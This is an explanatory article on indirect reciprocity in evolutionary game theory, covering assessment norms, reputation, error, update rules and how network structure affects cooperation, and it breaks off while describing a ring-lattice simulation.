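# Network structure and partner selection in indirect reciprocity

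## What is indirect reciprocity, and what does it mean to put it on a network?

Indirect reciprocity is a mechanism that can sustain cooperation among agents who may never meet twice. For example, A gives up something to help B. B never returns the favour, but C, who has heard what A did, later helps A. A's reputation therefore brings help from a third party, whereas direct reciprocity would require A and B to meet again so that B could return the favour. Biologists study the mechanism because humans cooperate so much with non-relatives. According to *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 2005), economists study it because one-off dealings between strangers are increasingly replacing long associations among relatives and neighbours.

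The term also covers upstream reciprocity, in which A helps B, and B then helps C because B has just been helped, whatever C may have done. Nowak and Sigmund call the reputation-based kind downstream, and they consider the upstream kind easier to exploit because the help is not directed to those who have helped others. Dubey and Chakraborty (2026), in *Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity*, simulate the two together on networks and find that upstream reciprocity peaks at a particular number of neighbours. Most authors who write "indirect reciprocity" without a qualifier mean the downstream kind.

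Most models of indirect reciprocity draw pairs at random from the whole population. Real agents meet some others far more often than the rest, and the standard way to represent this is a network, which records who is linked to whom. The modeller should then decide carefully what the links do, because a link can stand for several different things.

### The donation game

Most of the theory uses the donation game, in which a donor can give a recipient a benefit b at a cost c to itself, with b larger than c. If the donor refuses, both get 0. In a single encounter, the donor therefore does better by c if it refuses, whoever the recipient is. But if two agents each help the other once, each gets b − c, which is more than the 0 they would get if both refused.

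In some models, both players act at once, which gives the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms* (Podder, Righi and Takács, 2021) uses this version with b = 2 and c = 1. Each player gets 1 if both help and 0 if both refuse. If only one helps, the helper gets −1 and the other gets 2. Refusing therefore adds 1 to a player's own payoff, whatever the other player does.

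A reputation summarises how an agent has behaved as a donor, and others can consult it before deciding whether to help that agent. In most models it is either good or bad. Unconditional helpers (AllC in many papers) always help and unconditional defectors (AllD) never do, regardless of the recipient's reputation. Discriminators help only recipients with a good reputation.

Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, studied a population of discriminators who all share the same opinions. They showed that when judgements of a donor ignore the donor's earlier reputation, a good reputation is worth exactly b over the long run, the same as one extra act of help. A donor who refuses a good recipient saves c and, if the observers make no mistake, forfeits b. Helping can therefore leave the donor better off, but under random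 matching this requires the chance of knowing a recipient's reputation to exceed c/b.

### Four ways to judge a donor

An assessment rule turns a donor's action into the donor's new reputation. A first-order rule uses only the action. A second-order rule also uses the recipient's reputation, and a third-order rule adds the donor's previous reputation. *The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation in Regular Networks* (Sasaki, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2017) compares four first- and second-order rules that recur throughout the literature. The entries below give the donor's new reputation.

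| Rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

In defining simple standing, the text of Sasaki and colleagues reverses the recipient's reputation, but their table is correct. Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin (2021), in *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, give all four definitions correctly in words.

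The rules give the same result as long as the recipient has a good reputation, but three actions are enough to make their results differ. Suppose that W, X, Y and Z all start with good reputations.

1. X refuses to help W. Since W is good, X becomes bad under every rule.
2. Y refuses to help X. Under simple standing and stern judging Y stays good, because X deserved the refusal. Under image scoring and shunning Y becomes bad.
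3. Z helps X. Under image scoring and simple standing Z stays good. Under stern judging and shunning Z becomes bad, for having helped someone bad.

So Y and Z are both good under simple standing and both bad under shunning. Only Z is good under image scoring, and only Y is good under stern judging. A discriminator that meets Y in the next round will help under simple standing or stern judging. Under image scoring or shunning it will refuse, and the refusal will make its own reputation bad too.

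This is the old difficulty with image scoring. Y refused to help X, as a discriminator should, and Y's reputation suffers for it. Nowak and Sigmund describe such a refusal as a costly punishment, which benefits the community but harms whoever carries it out. A rule that exempts justified refusals removes that harm but needs more information. To judge Y, an observer must know that X was bad. X was bad only because X had refused to help W, who was good, and W's standing depended on what W had done to somebody else. On a network, W may be a long way from the observer. Sasaki and colleagues note that an agent's behaviour can therefore depend on third parties outside its neighbourhood.

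Image scoring began as a numerical system. In Nowak and Sigmund (1998), *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, a donor's score rises by one with each act of help and falls by one with each refusal. A strategy is a threshold t, and an agent helps if the recipient's score is at least t. In their simulations scores run from −5 to +5, so an agent with t = −5 helps everyone and an agent with t = +6 helps no one. The good-or-bad version in the table is a later simplification. Stern judging got its name from *Stern-Judging*, a simulation study in which the rule outcompeted other norms. Its appeal is that every encounter offers exactly one good move and one bad one, so a single action can always restore a lost reputation or destroy a good one.

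### The leading eight

The four rules are a small selection of those possible. A third-order rule assigns the donor a good or bad reputation for each of the eight combinations of donor's reputation, recipient's reputation and action, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. An action rule, which specifies when a donor should help, covers four combinations of reputations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 action rules and 256 × 16 = 4,096 ways to pair the two kinds of rule. Sigmund (2012) remarks in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity* that most of these pairs make no sense.

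The theoretical biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa went through all 4,096 and found eight norms, each an assessment rule with its action rule, that keep cooperation high and resist invasion. Glynatsi and colleagues summarise what the eight have in common:

- Good donors help good recipients and stay good by doing so.
- Anyone who refuses a good recipient becomes bad.
- A good donor may refuse a bad recipient and stay good.
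- A bad donor can become good again by helping a good recipient.

Image scoring and shunning fail the third condition. Simple standing and stern judging satisfy all four and are the only second-order rules among the eight.

Three cases remain open: a good donor who helps a bad recipient, a bad donor who helps a bad recipient, and a bad donor who refuses to help a bad recipient. Each donor can be judged good or bad, which gives the eight norms. Podder and colleagues sort these norms into three groups by what happens when two bad agents meet.

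| Group | Norms | What a bad donor does to a bad recipient | The donor's reputation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | L1 (standing), L2 (consistent standing) | helps | good after helping, bad after refusing |
| II | L3 (simple standing), L4, L5, L6 (stern judging) | refuses | good after refusing |
| III | L7 (staying), L8 (judging) | refuses | bad after either action |

The labels L1 to L8 follow Glynatsi and colleagues. "Standing" and "judging" without an adjective are third-order norms in groups I and III, and are easily confused with simple standing and stern judging, which both belong to group II. The grouping matters because under a group II norm, two bad defectors who refuse to help each other both gain good reputations, and each can then exploit the next discriminator it meets. Norms in groups I and III prevent this.

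Sigmund points out that the stability Ohtsuki and Iwasa proved protects a norm against agents who judge by the same rule but act differently, such as unconditional defectors, but not against agents who judge by another rule. The proof also assumes that agents are matched at random and that they all hold the same opinion of everyone.

### Who holds the opinion

That last assumption is public assessment. One observer judges each action, and the whole population adopts the verdict, even when it is mistaken. Radzvilavicius and colleagues note that this requires either an institution that broadcasts reputations or very rapid gossip. Under private assessment, each agent keeps its own list of reputations, and the lists can differ. In the model by Sasaki and colleagues, with 400 agents, the public version needs 400 reputations and the private version needs 400 × 399, or 159,600.

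Private lists may come to differ because agents see different actions, or because they see the same action and one of them gets it wrong. Under a second-order rule, the disagreement then spreads. Suppose one observer thinks X is bad, another thinks X is good, and both watch Y refuse to help X. Under simple standing, the first observer still thinks Y is good but the second thinks Y is bad, so they now disagree about Y as well. Under image scoring they agree about Y, because X's reputation does not affect the judgement.

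Some arrangements fall between the two extremes. In *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?*, Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues (2024) divide a population into groups and let one observer in each group broadcast only to that group, so members agree among themselves but may disagree with outsiders. A modeller must also decide what agents do when they lack information. Sigmund separates two cases that many papers write with the same symbol. In one, the recipient is a stranger and gets the benefit of the doubt. In the other, the donor knows the recipient but missed their latest action, so relies on an outdated opinion.

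Models usually include two kinds of error. An implementation error makes an agent act against its intention, for instance by refusing when it meant to help. An assessment error makes an observer record the opposite of the correct verdict. Sasaki and colleagues set the probability of each at 1%.

### How strategies spread

Evolutionary models assume that strategies with high payoffs become more common, not that agents reason their way to the best strategy. In Nowak and Sigmund's 1998 model, agents leave offspring at the end of each generation in proportion to their payoffs, and the offspring inherit the strategy but not the reputation.

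The alternative is imitation. Agent i compares its payoff Pᵢ with the payoff Pⱼ of some agent j, and copies j's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−s(Pⱼ − Pᵢ))),

where s sets how strongly payoffs count. With s = 1 and equal payoffs the probability is one half. If j is ahead by 2 it rises to 0.88, and if j is behind by 2 it falls to 0.12. Sasaki and colleagues use this formula with payoffs that agents have piled up over 50 periods, so large gaps arise easily and an agent will then almost always copy a richer neighbour and almost never a poorer one. A small mutation rate, 0.01 in their case, keeps reintroducing strategies that have died out.

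Podder and colleagues use other rules for updating strategies. In the local version of their model, an agent may switch to the strategy of its most successful neighbour. In the global version, it compares the average payoffs of the two strategies across the population. One very successful defector can therefore attract imitators in the local version, but it hardly changes the average in the global version.

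### The networks

Two agents who share a link are neighbours, and an agent's degree k is the number of its neighbours. An agent's clustering is the fraction of pairs of its neighbours that are linked to each other. The path length between two agents is the smallest number of links that leads from one to the other, and a network's path length is the average over all pairs.

The simplest network in this literature is the ring lattice. Agents sit in a circle, and each links to its k nearest neighbours, half on each side. With k = 4, an agent's neighbours form six pairs, three of which are linked, so clustering is 0.5. Distances are long, averaging about 50 links on a ring of 400 agents with k = 4, where the agent on the opposite side is 100 links away.

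A random graph, also called an Erdős–Rényi graph, gives every pair of agents the same probability of a link. Some agents get more links than others by chance. With 400 agents and an average degree of 4, clustering drops to about 0.01 and the average path is a little over four links.

The small-world graph of Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz lies between these two. It starts as a ring lattice, and each link is then rewired with probability p, which means moving one of its ends to a randomly chosen agent. The ring is intact at p = 0 and mostly gone at p = 1. The interesting values of p are small. In a ring of 400 agents with k = 4, which has 800 links, p = 0.05 turns about 40 links into shortcuts. Clustering stays above 0.4, while the average path shrinks to a small fraction of its original length.

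All three have fairly even degrees, but a scale-free network does not. In the usual construction, agents join one at a time and prefer to link to those who already have many links, so most agents have few neighbours and a handful of hubs have dozens.

When everyone is a neighbour of everyone else, local matching is the same as random matching. Increasing the degree therefore moves the model from a sparse network towards the well-mixed population of the standard theory. Sasaki and colleagues vary the degree over almost this whole range, starting from k = 2.

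Reducing the number of neighbours per agent, k, also makes the same agents meet repeatedly, whereas Nowak and Sigmund define the setting of indirect reciprocity so that no two agents meet more than once. In the model by Sasaki and colleagues, each agent acts as donor 50 times per generation. With k = 4, each neighbour gets about a dozen chances of help from it. If the whole population of 400 were available, the agent would have roughly a one in eight chance of meeting a given recipient even once. At k = 2, half of a neighbour's actions are directed at the agent itself. Much of what looks like reputation is then first-hand experience, which makes indirect reciprocity hard to distinguish from direct reciprocity.

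### Four things that can be local

A link in the network may determine whom an agent plays with, whose actions it hears about, or whose strategy it can copy. These are separate assumptions, and each has a global counterpart in which the agent can play with, hear about, or copy anyone in the population.

Under local matching, agents play the game with their neighbours. Under local information, news of an action reaches mainly agents close to those involved. Under local imitation, agents copy only successful neighbours. Without mutation, a new strategy on a ring of 400 agents with k = 4 therefore needs at least 100 generations to reach the far side, however high its payoff.

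A fourth matter is partner choice, which lets agents use reputations to decide whom to interact with. They can pass over a bad candidate, or cut a link and form another. Without this option, a discriminator with a bad partner can only refuse to help. Partner choice therefore means that an agent with a bad reputation may lose the whole interaction, not just the help.

The models introduced so far switch on different combinations.

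| Model | Who plays with whom | Who hears | Whom agents copy | Partner choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowak and Sigmund, basic 1998 model | anyone | everyone | no copying; offspring compete across the population | no |
| Sasaki and colleagues | neighbours | everyone | a random neighbour | no |
| Podder and colleagues | anyone | everyone, or the agent's neighbours | anyone, or the best neighbour | no |
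| Kawakatsu and colleagues | anyone | everyone, one group, or each observer alone | anyone | no |

Even these entries leave out some differences between models. In the model by Podder and colleagues, information is local in that only an agent's neighbours witness what it does, but a stranger about to play with that agent can ask one of them. In the private version of the model by Sasaki and colleagues, every agent watches every action in the population and forms its own view. Only interaction and copying are local. If cooperation in this model differs from cooperation in a well-mixed population, either local feature could be the cause, and varying the degree k cannot separate them because it changes both at once.

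## How far does reputation get without a network, and a network without reputation?

Agents with reputations may cooperate on a network because they benefit from the good reputation that helping earns, or simply because helpers do well when their neighbors are also helpers. Each mechanism can sustain cooperation without the other, and theorists have worked out for each how large the benefit must be relative to the cost. Any result that combines the two mechanisms has to be compared with what each achieves alone.

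### Reputation under random matching

Nowak and Sigmund derived their condition from a simplified version of image scoring. A reputation is good or bad and depends only on what the agent did when it was last a donor. In each round an agent is a donor or a recipient with equal probability, and its partner is a random member of the population. A discriminator knows the recipient's reputation with probability q. Otherwise it assumes the reputation is good and helps. After each round the game continues with probability w, so a generation lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average.

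Suppose that nearly everyone is a discriminator in good standing, and that one donor considers refusing.

1. Refusing saves c, and it gives the donor a bad reputation that lasts until its next turn as donor.
2. If the agent becomes a recipient in the meantime, its partner knows about the refusal with probability q and withholds help. With probability 1 − q the partner does not know and helps anyway. A good reputation therefore raises the expected benefit of that encounter from (1 − q)b to b, a gain of qb.
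3. Since the two roles are equally likely, an agent is a recipient once, on average, between two turns as donor, provided that the game goes on for long enough.
4. Helping therefore costs c and brings in qb. It pays only if q is larger than c/b.

The argument also requires the game to last long enough for helpers to be rewarded. If another round follows with probability w, a player can expect w/(2 − w) turns as recipient, which is less than one, before the next turn as donor. Helping then gives a net benefit if qb × w/(2 − w) exceeds c. Nowak and Sigmund express this as a condition on the average number of rounds, which must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). In their standard example, b = 1, c = 0.1 and q = 1, so the average must exceed 1.1/0.9, or about 1.2 rounds.

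The example assumes a generous benefit, ten times the cost. The table compares it with a benefit of only twice the cost, the ratio that Podder and colleagues use.

| Chance q of knowing the recipient's reputation | Minimum average rounds, b/c = 10 | Minimum average rounds, b/c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | no number is enough |
| 0.2 | 3 | no number is enough |
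| 0.11 | 21 | no number is enough |

Both conditions concern a population in which discriminators are already common. A discriminator surrounded by defectors helps strangers and gets nothing back, so discriminators spread only if their share exceeds c(2 − w)/(bwq); otherwise defectors win. With b = 1, c = 0.1 and two rounds on average, this threshold is 30% if everyone knows every reputation and 60% if q is one half. Under random matching, reputation can therefore maintain cooperation much more easily than it can start it.

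In simulations with the full range of scores, discriminators did spread, because the population began with a random mixture of strategies. Nowak and Sigmund took 100 agents and drew 125 pairs per generation, so each agent had 2.5 encounters in its life on average. Every score was public. After 166 generations all the agents had the threshold t = 0, so they helped anyone whose score was not negative. They found that about two encounters per lifetime are enough for this. This is surprisingly few, because others can punish a defector only if it is a donor first and a recipient afterwards, and with two encounters the chance of that is only one in four.

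### More agents, the same number of witnesses

Public scores are an idealisation, so Nowak and Sigmund also simulated a population in which only some agents see each act. The recipient and an average of ten randomly chosen observers updated their opinion of the donor. Everyone else kept their existing opinion, and strangers had a score of 0 by default. Each agent had about 20 encounters per generation, with b = 1 and c = 0.1 as before. The second column of the table gives the long-run share of cooperative strategies, which help strangers because their threshold is 0 or less. The other two columns are derived from the set-up.

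| Population | Cooperative strategies | Chance that the donor's next partner knows of a given act | Chance that a given agent knows of at least one of ten acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 58% | over 99% |
| 50 | 47% | 22% | 92% |
| 100 | 18% | 11% | 69% |

The third column is 11 informed agents divided by the number of possible partners, which is 19, 49 or 99. At 100 agents, this share has fallen almost to c/b, which is 10% here, and cooperation has mostly collapsed. The match with the formula is only rough because scores accumulate in this simulation, so an agent that missed the latest act may remember an earlier one. By the end of a generation, most agents know something about most others (last column), but they learn it late, after a defector has already taken help from many partners.

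The number of witnesses stays at ten as the population grows, so the donor's next partner is less and less likely to have seen the act. A network could remove this effect of population size if the agents who see an act are also the ones who later decide whether to help the donor.

### Why image scoring is unstable

None of the four steps above depends on whether the recipient deserved help. A discriminator that meets a known defector can, like any other donor, either save c or keep a reputation worth about qb. If q is larger than c/b, it should help the defector too. So under image scoring, the same condition that lets discriminators keep defectors out also means that each discriminator would do better to stop discriminating.

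The payoff formulas in Nowak and Sigmund support this. One example has b = 1, c = 0.1 and w = 0.5, with public reputations and a population of 45% unconditional helpers, 45% discriminators and 10% defectors. In the version where every agent acts in both roles each round, an unconditional helper ends up 0.25 ahead of a defector, and a discriminator only 0.23 ahead.

Once the defectors are gone, discriminators and unconditional helpers behave identically and earn the same, so their shares drift at random. If discriminators become rare, defectors can return, and discriminators can later displace them. Nowak and Sigmund saw endless cycles of this kind when they added mutation to their simulations. Cooperation lasted much longer when they left out the unconditional helpers, because those helpers made the population vulnerable to defectors.

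Frequent attacks by defectors can even make cooperation safer. Nowak and Sigmund worked this out for a game of exactly two rounds, with each agent in both roles in each round. Take b = 1 and c = 0.1 again, and start from a population without defectors:

- If discriminators make up more than 20%, a few invading defectors die out at once.
- If they make up between 11% and 20%, the defectors multiply at first but then die out, and they leave behind a larger share of discriminators than they found.
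- If they make up less than 11%, the defectors take over.

The middle case arises because a discriminator can refuse a defector in the last round without suffering for it later, and so does better than the unconditional helpers while defectors are present. Regular small invasions therefore push the share of discriminators back up before it can drift below 11%. If defectors appear only rarely, the share may already have fallen below that level when they arrive. This protection depends on a fixed number of rounds, because the middle range disappears when the number is random.

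Nowak and Sigmund also tried strategies that look at the donor's own score. Agents that considered both their own score and the recipient's, for example by helping if the recipient's score was high enough or their own was too low, could cooperate in 70% to 80% of encounters. When agents looked only at their own score, cooperation fell below 0.1%. An individual agent has good reason to care only about its own score, but if every agent does so, a good score no longer brings any help.

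Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein pursued the objection in *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity* (2001), simulating a population divided into groups with migration between them. They found that image scoring did well only if random drift was strong or helpers lost very little by helping. The original simulations had both features, with at most 100 agents and helpers losing one tenth of what recipients gained. Strategies based on standing, which excuse a refusal to help a bad recipient, usually did better. The same caution applies to network models, because a network often splits a population into small neighbourhoods where chance has more influence than in the population as a whole.

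### Errors, and what an observer needs to know

The argument so far assumes that agents always do what they intend. In *A tale of two defectors* (2003), Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd added errors and showed that image scoring can then no longer sustain indirect reciprocity, whereas a standing strategy is evolutionarily stable. Only standing distinguishes between the two defectors of the title, an agent that refuses to help because it is selfish and one that refuses because the recipient has a bad reputation. They also found that indirect reciprocity is highly sensitive to how much information is available.

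Image scoring collapses when agents sometimes fail to help by accident. Berger and Grüne (2014), in *Evolutionary Stability of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, consider discriminators who look at one past act of the recipient and help if it was an act of help. If agents helped in a fraction p of past encounters, and an agent who means to help fails with probability e, then a discriminator helps with probability (1 − e)p. This is smaller than p for any positive p, so cooperation keeps falling until nobody helps. Even a very small e eventually has this effect, because each accidental refusal provokes further refusals and nothing in the rule stops the chain.

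Berger and Grüne's main result, though, is a defence of image scoring. They attribute the collapse to discriminators observing only one past act. If a discriminator instead looks at two past acts, chosen at random, and refuses only if both were refusals, an isolated mistake no longer sets off a chain of refusals. The discriminator then helps with probability (1 − e)(1 − (1 − p)²). With 5% errors, cooperation settles at 94.7%, very close to the 95% that unconditional helpers would achieve.

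Whether this tolerant strategy also resists invaders depends on the ratio of helping's cost to its benefit, c/b. With two observations and 5% errors, Berger and Grüne's stability condition holds if c/b is between 0.0975 and 0.19. Below that range, unconditional helpers can invade because the tolerant agents save too little by refusing, and above it, stricter discriminators can invade. With 1% errors, the range falls to between 0.02 and 0.04. Observing more acts allows more degrees of tolerance, each with its own range. A discriminator that observes n acts and refuses only if all of them were refusals can maintain some cooperation as long as e is below 1 − 1/n. Image scoring can therefore be stable, but only for particular combinations of cost, error and memory.

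An image scorer with a longer memory needs several reports about each agent but, unlike standing, needs none about that agent's recipients. Berger and Grüne add that most higher-order rules depend on agents passing on reputations truthfully and without losing any payoff by doing so. If building or spreading a reputation lowers an agent's payoff even slightly, agents have a reason to leave the work to others, and cooperation can fail as a result.

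Agents also need a policy towards strangers. Panchanathan and Boyd found that if indirect reciprocity evolves at all, selection should favour trusting them. Nowak and Sigmund similarly found that under image scoring, once discriminators make up more than a fraction c/b of the population, those more willing to trust strangers outcompete the more suspicious ones. Sigmund also notes that if agents get to know more of the others as they age, a mixture of discriminators and unconditional helpers can become properly stable.

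### Help that travels in a circle

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled indirect reciprocity in 1989 without reputations that the whole population could consult. In their model, which Nowak and Sigmund describe, agents stand in a fixed circle where A can help B, B can help C, C can help D, and D can help A. One conditional strategy is to keep helping as long as you receive help, so A watches what D does. The other is to keep helping as long as the agent you help passes help on, so A watches what B does for C. The second strategy works much better but is harder to carry out, because A has to observe an encounter it takes no part in.

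Boyd and Richerson concluded that indirect reciprocity is less likely to evolve than direct reciprocity, and that it works only in small, closed, long-lasting loops. In a loop of twenty members, a defector's refusal to help has to pass through the nineteen others before it hurts the defector. Nowak and Sigmund attributed this pessimistic result to the absence of image scores, and objected that human social networks are far more fluid than a permanent circle. With scores, anyone who has heard about an act can reciprocate, so the return doesn't depend on a particular chain of agents.

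### How clusters protect helpers

Agents in all these models respond to what others have done, but on a network cooperation can survive without such responses. In *Evolutionary games and spatial chaos* (1992), Martin Nowak and Robert May placed unconditional helpers and defectors on a square lattice and let each copy its most successful neighbour. Helpers survived by forming clusters.

To see why, suppose that each agent plays with the eight agents around it, and that a straight line separates a cluster of helpers from the defectors. A helper next to the line has five helpers and three defectors as neighbours. It gives help eight times and receives it five times, so it earns 5b − 8c. A defector just across the line has three helpers as neighbours and earns 3b. If b = 5 and c = 1, the helper earns 17 and the defector 15, so the defector copies the helper and the cluster grows. This happens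 whenever b is more than four times c. Under random matching the defector would always earn more, because both would meet the same mix of partners and only the helper would lose c by helping.

EvoLudo, a collection of simulations by the mathematician Christoph Hauert, shows such clusters expanding along straight boundaries while defectors eat into them at corners and along ragged edges. A helper at the corner of a square block has only three helpful neighbours, and in the example above it earns 7. When each place goes to the best player nearby, EvoLudo's general limit for cluster survival also comes to a benefit of roughly four times the cost in the donation game. Clustering therefore protects helpers only in a fairly narrow range of conditions, and noise in the copying or irregularities in the lattice tend to narrow that range further.

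### The benefit-to-cost ratio and the number of neighbours

*A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) gives a more general rule. Each agent is either an unconditional helper, who helps all k of its neighbours, or a defector. At each step a random agent dies, and its neighbours compete for the empty place in proportion to their fitness. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* interprets the same procedure socially, so that a random agent decides to change its strategy and copies a neighbour's, preferring successful neighbours.

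Selection is weak in this model, which means that the game has only a small effect on fitness. The authors then calculate the probability that a single helper's strategy eventually takes over a population of N agents. If the game made no difference, this would be 1/N. Selection favours helping if the probability is higher than that, and on a large network where everyone has k neighbours this requires

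b/c > k.

The rule comes from comparing a helper and a defector that compete for the same empty place. Both had the dead agent as a neighbour, so whatever they gained from it cancels out. Among their other k − 1 neighbours, the helper has on average exactly one more helper than the defector, because local copying leaves agents with the same strategy close together. The helper therefore gains b more than the defector but loses c for each of the k neighbours it helps. Its net advantage is b − kc, which is positive if b/c is larger than k.

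With k = 4 and c = 1, the helper comes out ahead by 1 if the benefit is 5 and behind by 1 if it is 3. Helping spreads less easily when agents have more neighbours, because the helper gives up c for each neighbour but clustering still provides only one extra helpful neighbour. At b/c = 10, helping can spread if agents have up to nine neighbours, but at b/c = 2 it cannot spread even on a ring where each agent has only two.

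Ohtsuki and colleagues checked the rule on rings, lattices, random graphs and scale-free networks of 100 and 500 agents, with average degrees from 2 to 10 and a million simulation runs per data point. They found that the rule was necessary but not quite sufficient, because in populations of this size the benefit has to be somewhat larger than kc. The gap between the required benefit and kc was widest on irregular networks with a high average degree, and it narrowed as the population grew.

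Benjamin Allen and colleagues later solved the problem for any network in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2017). Their method traces strategies backwards in time. For a walk of n random steps along the links from a random agent, τₙ is the average time since the agents at the two ends got their strategies from a common source. Under the same death and replacement procedure, selection favours helping if τ₃ is larger than τ₁ and b/c exceeds τ₂/(τ₃ − τ₁). If τ₃ is not larger than τ₁, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour helping.

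If everyone has k neighbours, this threshold is (N − 2)/(N/k − 2). For k = 10, it is 12.3 in a population of 100 and 10.4 in a population of 500, and it approaches 10 as the population grows. This explains the gap in the simulations. Under this formula, helping cannot spread if each agent is linked to half the population or more, however large the benefit.

For networks made of communities with different degrees, *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* replaces k with a weighted average of the communities' degrees.

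### Everything depends on who competes with whom

Ohtsuki and colleagues compared three ways of updating strategies. The rule b/c > k holds for one of them, but the other two look just as reasonable and give different results.

| Procedure | What happens at each step | Condition for helping to spread | With k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death–birth | a random agent dies and its neighbours compete for the place | b/c > k | b/c > 4 |
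| Imitation | a random agent keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour, in proportion to fitness | b/c > k + 2 | b/c > 6 |
| Birth–death | an agent reproduces in proportion to fitness and its offspring replaces a random neighbour | none | never |

Counting neighbours also explains the last row. Under birth–death updating, the deciding competition is between a helper and a defector who are next to each other. The helper has one more helper among its other neighbours than the defector does, but the defector also has the helper itself as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same amount of help, and the helper has the lower payoff because only it gives help. Under death–birth updating, the competitors are on either side of an empty place, so the defector doesn't receive help from its competitor, and the helper can benefit from its additional helping neighbour.

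This result is uncomfortable because, as Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013) point out in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, the two procedures differ only in the order of birth and death. In both, reproduction depends on fitness and death is random. They propose a mixture of the two, since real populations follow neither order strictly. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016) proved in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* that birth–death updating never favours cooperation from any initial arrangement of helpers and defectors, not just from a single helper.

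Whether helping can spread also depends on whether success affects birth or death. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* considers versions in which success affects an agent's chance of dying rather than its chance of reproducing, and the results swap. If a random agent reproduces and its less successful neighbours are more likely to make way for the offspring, the condition is the same as for ordinary death–birth updating. If unsuccessful agents anywhere are more likely to die and a random neighbour fills the place, helping can never spread. In the two favourable procedures, the location is random and the neighbours there then compete on fitness. In the two unfavourable ones, agents compete with the whole population first, and the network has no effect on the condition. Helping then spreads only if −(N − 1)c − b is positive, which is impossible when b and c are both positive.

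Local matching alone does not produce the benefit of clustering. Strategies must also spread locally, and fitness must matter in a local comparison. Even these conditions may not be enough. In the imitation formula that Sasaki and colleagues use, an agent compares itself with one neighbour. Because the two are adjacent, the neighbour count is the same as for birth–death updating, and clustering gives helpers no advantage under weak selection. Their model uses strong selection, however, and the weak-selection result does not settle that case. A study of reputation on a ring therefore needs a control run without discriminators, under the same imitation rule.

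*Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* notes that agents can play along one set of links while strategies spread along another. Most of the results above assume that the two sets are the same.

### Do hubs make cooperation easier?

Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco found in simulations that cooperation did much better on scale-free networks than on networks where everyone has a similar number of links (*Scale-free networks provide a unifying framework for the emergence of cooperation*, 2005).

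Suppose b = 5 and c = 1, and a hub has 40 neighbours, half of whom help. A hub that helps everyone earns 20 × 5 − 40 = 60. An ordinary defector with four neighbours, two of them helpful, earns 10. If it is linked to the hub, it will probably copy the hub and start helping, which raises the hub's income further. A hub that defects earns 100 at first, but its neighbours copy it too, and it earns nothing once they have stopped helping. Helping is therefore more stable than defecting at a hub.

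The argument relies on adding up the payoffs from all of an agent's links. If agents compare their average payoff per link instead, the helpful hub earns 1.5 and the ordinary defector 2.5, so the defector has no reason to copy the hub. In later simulations, averaging removed most of the advantage of scale-free networks. The right measure depends on the application. Someone with forty trading partners may well be richer than someone with four, but maintaining forty relationships also takes time and effort that the total payoff leaves out.

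The favourable result for hubs requires both that income grows with the number of links and that agents respond strongly to differences in income. Ohtsuki and colleagues also added up payoffs, but selection was weak in their model, so a hub's large income hardly increased its chance of passing on its strategy. On their scale-free networks, helping needed, if anything, a slightly larger benefit than the rule b/c > k predicts.

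### The two thresholds side by side

The rule for networks can also be written 1/k > c/b, which has the same form as q > c/b. Both papers compare their result with Hamilton's rule from kin selection theory, under which animals evolve to help a relative if their relatedness exceeds c/b. Relatedness is replaced by the chance of knowing a partner's reputation (q) in one rule and by one divided by the number of neighbours (1/k) in the other.

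By this measure, a network with k = 4 promotes cooperation only as much as a one in four chance of knowing a partner's reputation (q = 1/4). If everyone knows every reputation and the game lasts long enough, discriminators can resist defectors whenever b exceeds c, whereas unconditional helpers on that network need b to exceed 4c. Reputation is the weaker mechanism only when q is below 1/k.

The comparison is loose because the condition on q determines whether established discriminators can keep out a few defectors, while the condition on k determines whether a single helper has a better than neutral chance of taking over a population of defectors. Under random matching, discriminators cannot take over by selection alone, since they first have to reach a threshold share of the population. So a network might help reputation most when discriminators are rare, by letting them interact mainly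 with one another, even if it adds little once they are common.

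## Does reputation support more cooperation when agents play only their lattice neighbours?

Whether reputation supports more cooperation among lattice neighbours depends on the assessment rule. Sasaki and colleagues ran simple standing, stern judging, shunning and image scoring on rings with different numbers of neighbours. Simple standing kept cooperation near its maximum at almost every neighbourhood size, so restricting partners could add little. Stern judging did equally well, but only with public assessment. Shunning kept cooperation low. Only image scoring clearly benefited from a limited neighbourhood. It did best with an intermediate number of neighbours and failed when nearly everyone could meet nearly everyone else.

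### The ring experiment

The 400 agents are unconditional helpers, defectors or discriminators, and all the discriminators in a run use the same assessment rule. In each generation, each agent acts 50 times towards its neighbours on the ring, then compares payoffs with one of them. Mutation changes the strategies of about four agents per generation. Sasaki and colleagues varied the degree, the ratio of benefit to cost, and whether assessment was public or private.

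In a control without discriminators, no cooperation evolved at any degree. The case k = 2 shows why unconditional helpers struggle. Suppose a row of helpers borders a row of defectors. Each helper acts 50 times, about 25 times towards each neighbour. The last helper in the row receives 25b from the helper behind it and loses 50c. The first defector receives 25b from that last helper and loses nothing. The defector scores 50c more however large b is, so the defectors advance.

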